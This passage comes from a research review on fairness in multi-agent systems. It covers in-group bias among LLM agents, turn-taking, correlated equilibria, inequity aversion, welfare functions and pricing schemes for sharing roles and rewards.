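| **OLMo** | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Visible labels increased the bias in every model. Limiting each agent to two cooperative actions or alliance offers per ten of its turns did not increase the bias further. However, this limit may have hidden some favouritism because it restricted cooperation, the action that builds the most trust.

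Agents rarely attacked the other group. They mostly gave it more neutral replies and gave their own group more compliments or cooperation. Counting actions by type alone would not reveal this, because the difference is in who received them.

Both groups in the simulation favoured their own members, but with ten members each, neither came out ahead. In the Falcon runs, trust was about 0.67 within each group and 0.62 between them in both directions. If one group had been much smaller, its members would have met fewer partners inclined to favour them. The agents earned no payoffs, so the study measures unequal treatment but not unequal rewards.

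### Learned from people or from each other?

Lee attributes the bias to the human writing the models were trained on. The models can't have learned anything about Kappas or Tilons, which are invented names, but they could have learned that people tend to favour their own group. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare these models with models trained on different text.

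The simulation's trust rules also enlarged the bias in the models' choices. In a version without language models, Lee made agents compliment their own group ten percentage points more often than the other group, and the trust gap reached about 0.12 after 500 turns.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separates the effect of a label from the effect of past interaction. Groups of eight agents with arbitrary team names spent ten rounds dividing points between members of their own team and the other team. Chen then compared their choices with and without this history. Chen measured favouritism as the points, out of ten, that an agent gave to its own team minus the points it gave to the other.

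When agents couldn't keep any points, the label alone produced a median favouritism of about 6 points in the 12 models that showed a clear effect. When they could keep points, this fell to about 2. Adding the history then raised favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided points almost evenly with or without the history.

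Chen also gave the OpenAI models invented histories. Favouritism nearly vanished when agents had seen everyone treated equally, and it reversed when they had seen their own team favour the other. Much of the bias therefore comes from copying what the group does. But when agents create the history themselves, even a small initial preference for their own team gives other agents something to copy. The tendency to copy a group may also come from human writing, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of copying from the effect of human writing.

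Axtell and colleagues' agents provide clearer evidence that interaction can be enough, since they learned from no human text and had no preference for their own group. Neural networks can also develop group expectations from experience. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025), agents gather wood or stone and can sell it only if a buyer correctly guesses which they are offering. When an agent's identity code reflected its group and most of the group had the same skill, members with the other skill increasingly gathered and sold what they were worse at. The pattern grew stronger as new agents replaced old ones. The labels carried some information about skill, so they were not completely arbitrary.

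A built-in bias can also determine whether a division follows the labels. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 agents that learn opinions from one another and come to trust those who agree with them. Without any group bias, the agents still split into two camps, but the camps were unrelated to their labels. When enough agents were more inclined to believe messages from their own group, the camps lined up with the labels. With a stronger bias, agents trusted their own group whether or not they shared its opinions.

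## Ways to share roles and rewards more evenly

Two agents in the 10/6 game can keep the benefits of separate roles and still earn equal rewards if they take turns on option A. Each then gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8, compared with 5 in the symmetric equilibrium. They can also use a shared coin flip each round to decide who takes A and who takes B, which gives each an expected reward of 8. They can't both average more than 8, because the most they can earn together in a round is 16.

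Turn-taking equalises rewards after every second round, while coin flips can favour one agent for some time. After ten flips, an agent's average reward typically differs from 8 by about 0.6, and after 100 flips by about 0.2. The choice between the two methods matters more when agents need regular access. If ten agents rotate through a single place, each waits nine rounds between turns. If they draw lots every round, an agent has a 4% chance of getting no turn in the next 30 rounds.

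### Why an agent would obey the coin

The coin flip is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Cigler and Faltings (2014) credit to Robert Aumann in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*. A device picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that all the agents know, and recommends to each agent its own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payoff by disobeying while the others obey. In the 10/6 game, an agent knows from its own recommendation that its partner will choose the other option. Disobeying would cut its payoff from 10 to 0 or from 6 to 4, so it obeys. The same reasoning applies to turn-taking, with the round number in place of the coin.

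Swapping roles isn't always better than mixing. In the game of chicken described earlier, the unequal roles give payoffs of 7 and 2, so agents that swap them average 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 they get in the symmetric equilibrium. A coordinator that makes private recommendations can do better. Suppose it picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both agents swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. An agent told to drive straight knows that the other will swerve, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. An agent told to swerve doesn't know what the other will do. It expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from driving straight. Both agents therefore obey, and each averages 5. This wouldn't work with a public coin, because an agent that knew the other would swerve would drive straight.

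*Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) explains that finding the best correlated equilibrium is a linear programme, because the total cost and the conditions for agents to obey the coordinator are both linear in the probabilities. A designer could also require equal expected rewards, which is another linear condition. But someone has to run the coordinator, and the agents have to trust it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator adds overhead and delay and creates a new way for the system to fail.

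### A signal that means nothing

Agents can share roles without a coordinator if they all see the same changing signal, such as a clock or the decimal part of a share price. Cigler and Faltings designed a learning rule for agents that share radio channels, where two transmissions on the same channel both fail. Each agent starts with a table that lists a random channel for each value of the signal. If a transmission succeeds, the agent keeps that entry. After a collision, it sometimes changes the entry to "stay silent". A silent agent listens to a random channel and takes it over if it is free.

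For each signal value, the agents settle on a random efficient division of the channels. More signal values make the outcome fairer, because an agent that gets no channel for one value may get one for another. If ten agents share one channel, an agent has a 35% chance of never getting access when there are ten signal values, but only about a 0.5% chance when there are 50. Once the agents have learned, the method loses little efficiency, whereas random access uses only about 37% of a channel's capacity.

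The method assumes that agents are willing to cooperate. Cigler and Faltings warn of a "bully" that keeps using the resource until everyone else gives up. In the 10/6 game, a bully would always choose A. If its partner keeps following the coin, they clash half the time, so the partner averages 5 and the bully averages 7, which is 1 less than it would get by following the coin too. But the partner could raise its average to 6 by always taking B, and a learner that responds to its payoffs will tend to do so. The bully then gets 10 every round. Bullying is even harder to resist when failed attempts carry no penalty, as when transmitting is free, because the bully loses nothing while it waits for the others to yield. Cigler and Faltings therefore suggest making agents pay to use the resource.

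Equivariant policies make teammates swap actions when they swap places, but two agents in exactly the same position still need something to tell them apart. Turn-taking also solves this problem by giving each agent its own place in the rotation.

### Do learners discover turn-taking?

People sometimes share rewards more evenly by taking turns. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two players got 3 and 2 if they chose different options and nothing if they chose the same one. Players took turns much more often when they moved gradually towards their choices and could see each other's movements. Some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

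Papadopoulos and colleagues tested simple Q-learners, which keep a table of how much reward each action tends to bring. Between two and ten agents start two steps from a jar of honey, and at each step they either move or wait. An agent that arrives alone gets a reward of 100. If several arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, but if all the agents arrive together, none gets anything. Under perfect alternation, each of the *n* agents wins alone once in every *n* consecutive episodes.

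The main score is 1 for perfect alternation and falls when agents tie or the same one keeps winning. These figures are for agents that could see who had won the previous episode:

| Agents | Random moves | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.486 | 0.322 |
| **3** | 0.359 | 0.142 |
| **5** | 0.243 | 0.062 |
| **10** | 0.111 | 0.048 |

The learners did worse than agents that moved at random, although their rewards looked fair. With five agents, the ratio between the lowest and highest total reward was 0.96. (This ratio leaves out agents that earn nothing, so it can also hide complete exclusion.)

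The five-agent results suggest that the learners mostly arrived together, although Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that they concentrate access more than chance would. On a second score, which is higher when agents win alone and when the winners vary, a permanent monopoly would get 0.20, while the learners got only 0.099. The payoffs help explain this, because with three or more agents, one that joins in on another's turn gets a small share instead of nothing. In the 10/6 game, by contrast, an agent that takes A out of turn loses 2.

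Knowing the last winner is enough for a fixed rotation in which agent 2 follows agent 1, agent 3 follows agent 2, and so on, so memory wasn't the main obstacle for these agents. Other agents in the study saw only the current positions, which are the same at the start of every episode. With fixed, deterministic rules, they would repeat the same episode forever, so they could have taken turns only by continuing to learn or explore.

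### Turn-taking by language models

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played a repeated battle of the sexes against a partner that alternated between the two events, but it kept choosing its own favourite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with human players, who typically take turns, and describes a gap between understanding an opponent and acting on that understanding.

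To take turns, agents have to switch actions out of step with each other. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, paired copies of four small models for ten rounds of several games. One was a version of chicken in which both agents get 3 if they both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. Both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions after every round in 583 of 600 pairs. In 88% of those pairs, they switched in unison, alternating between yielding together and clashing. They averaged 1.5 each per round, while taking turns would have given them 3.

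When the agents could send each other a short message before each round, they switched much less often across all the games and earned more, mainly because both chose the cooperative action more often. When both cooperate, they share rewards equally without having to take turns. Choosing the same action would work less well in the 10/6 game, where it earns each agent at most 4.

Models can follow a rotation if they plan ahead. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B act as competing sellers. The prompt described a pattern in which they took turns running promotions, and included an instruction to expect the other copy to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200, neither agents that chose directly nor agents that first predicted the other's next move ever followed the pattern. Agents that inferred the other's strategy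 and simulated the outcomes of different plans followed it in every one of those rounds, in all 20 runs. When these agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the figure fell from 100% to 76%.

The prompt supplied the rotation, so this experiment shows that a model can follow a turn-taking scheme but not that it would come up with one. The models in these tests were also old or small, and the strongest current models may do better.

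Other experiments measure coordination without showing who benefits. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. This measure would count a pair as coordinated even if they always chose the same agent's favourite. Communication doesn't reliably help in this game either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages when they played in English or Arabic.

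### Making inequality costly

Designers can also change what the agents try to maximise. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people. If agent *i* gets *r*ᵢ in a group of *N*, its utility is:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × (sum of its shortfalls behind better-off agents) − β/(*N* − 1) × (sum of its leads over worse-off agents)

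The α term penalizes an agent for being behind, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt.

For the 10/6 split, the formula gives the agent on A a utility of 10 − 4β and the agent on B a utility of 6 − 4α. If α is above 0.5, the agent on B would rather switch to A, even though this lowers both payoffs to 4. If β is also below 2.5, both agents always choose A. The outcome is equal, but each agent gets less than it would in either unequal role. These agents would also disobey the coin. The β term does no better on its own, because the agent on A would get 0 by switching and so stays unless β is above 2.5.

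Comparing rewards over a longer period avoids this problem. Hughes and colleagues use a running total that gives less weight to older rewards. If each reward loses 5% of its weight per round, the gap between agents in fixed roles with rewards of 10 and 6 per round grows to 80, while the gap between agents that take turns stays at about 2. This gives an agent that dislikes inequality a reason to take turns.

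Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two games with groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, which earns them nothing directly. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two consistently did much of the cleaning. The group harvested more apples, but the agents still had different roles. The approach works only if most of the group has this dislike (the β term), because a selfish agent can leave the cleaning to the others.

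In Harvest, where agents must avoid using up the apples, the α term helped most, and one agent with it was enough. That agent fined others that took too much, and each fine took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. With α at 5, the value that worked best, an agent gains 1.25 in utility for each apple by which it narrows a rival's lead, so a fine is worthwhile once the rival is a few apples ahead. The apples lasted longer, but the agents lost a large part of their rewards to fines, a problem that also arose in the harvest experiment of Mohamed and colleagues.

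Gros's envy term also compares rewards, but it benefits agents that are ahead. For a 10/6 split, it raises the payoff of the agent with 10 by 0.22ε, while inequity aversion lowers that agent's utility by 4β. Gros's term therefore reinforces the strategies of agents that are already doing well. Agents that are behind lose under both formulas. In Gros's model, they respond by spreading their choices over more options, while under inequity aversion they benefit from anything that closes the gap, including harming a rival.

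### Giving more weight to the worst-off

A designer who controls all the agents can instead train them to maximise a welfare function, which combines everyone's rewards into one number. A plain sum ignores how the rewards are divided. Functions that favour the worst-off include the lowest reward and, if all rewards are positive, their product:

| | Fixed roles (10 and 6) | Taking turns (8 and 8) | Symmetric equilibrium (5 and 5) |
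|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| **Lowest reward** | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| **Product** | 60 | 64 | 25 |

Both fairness-sensitive functions rank turn-taking first, but they also rank fixed roles above the symmetric equilibrium. The choice of function matters more in Chicken Coop, where the sum of rewards ranks the linear hierarchy above the symmetric equilibrium. Using the lowest reward reverses that order because the bottom agent earns less in the hierarchy.

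The function has to apply to rewards over many rounds. If it applies to each round separately, the lowest reward is 6 whether the agents take turns or not, so they have no incentive to swap roles.

Maximising the lowest reward can greatly reduce the other agents' rewards, since it favours any gain for the worst-off agent over any loss to the others. Training all the agents on one welfare score also gives them a shared team reward, which can produce lazy agents. And if agents report their own rewards, one could understate its reward to get more help. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a related trade-off for a planner who divides up a resource: equal shares may weaken the incentive to contribute, while shares in proportion to contributions may amplify existing advantages.

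### Charging for the better role

Payments can equalise rewards without changing who does what. If the agent on A pays 2 to the agent on B whenever they split up, both get 8 in every round, and neither gains by switching. The payment helps even if the agents keep choosing at random, because it makes the best common probability of choosing A, two thirds, an equilibrium.

Suppose that 60 regulars at the El Farol bar each get 1 from an uncrowded night and the 40 people at home get nothing. Charging 0.90 for entry and dividing the takings equally among all 100 would leave each regular with 0.64 and everyone else with 0.54. The total would still be 60. A charge of exactly 1 would close the gap, but the regulars would then have almost no reason to keep going, so their roles might not last. In either case, access stays as unequal as before. The charge also makes bullying less attractive, because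 the better role is no longer worth much more than the other.

The result depends on who keeps the money. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) models the bar as a player that learns to set prices. Each night, the bar chooses a discount from a base price to maximise its long-run profit while keeping attendance between a minimum and its capacity. Customers meanwhile learn from prices and from the part of the crowd they can see.

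The bar's objective doesn't reward fairness. The bar could prevent crowding and still charge the regulars nearly everything a good night is worth to them, which would make customers' rewards more equal by leaving them all close to zero. Polenakis and colleagues ask whether a strategic bar improves efficiency or just extracts more from its customers. Customers might also exploit the bar by staying away until it offers a discount. If people's budgets differ, a price can exclude those who need the resource most.

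### Controlling who sees whom

An operator that can't change payoffs may still be able to change what agents see. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* tests this with ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B that play six games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent sees its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. Each link the experimenters add lets one agent see another's past actions, and with the maximum of 90 links, every agent sees those of all the others.

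In the El Farol game, where the bar has room for seven of the ten agents, total reward tended to fall as the experimenters added links. The agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do, and the experimenters suggest that this made too many of them go or stay away at once. More links also reduced the total in two games where agents have an incentive to let others contribute. Adding links helped or made little difference in the other three games, where what attracts an individual agent also tends to benefit the group.

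The layout of the links also affected the total reward. With 40 links, agents in El Farol and the two contribution games did worst when the links formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge. Their total reward was 13% to 33% lower than with the best layout. A layout with a few highly connected agents tended to do best, but it gives some agents more information than others, which they might be able to exploit. The study measured only total rewards, so it doesn't show whether any layout shared access or rewards more evenly. It also used a single small model and only one game in which agents needed to spread out.

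Hiding identities has a clearer effect on inequality in Chicken Coop, where it can help the agent at the bottom while lowering the group's average reward. In the earlier example with two permanent hawks, that average falls from 1.5 to about 0.13. Anonymity also makes turn-taking harder, since an agent that doesn't know who went last can't tell whose turn it is unless everyone follows a common schedule.
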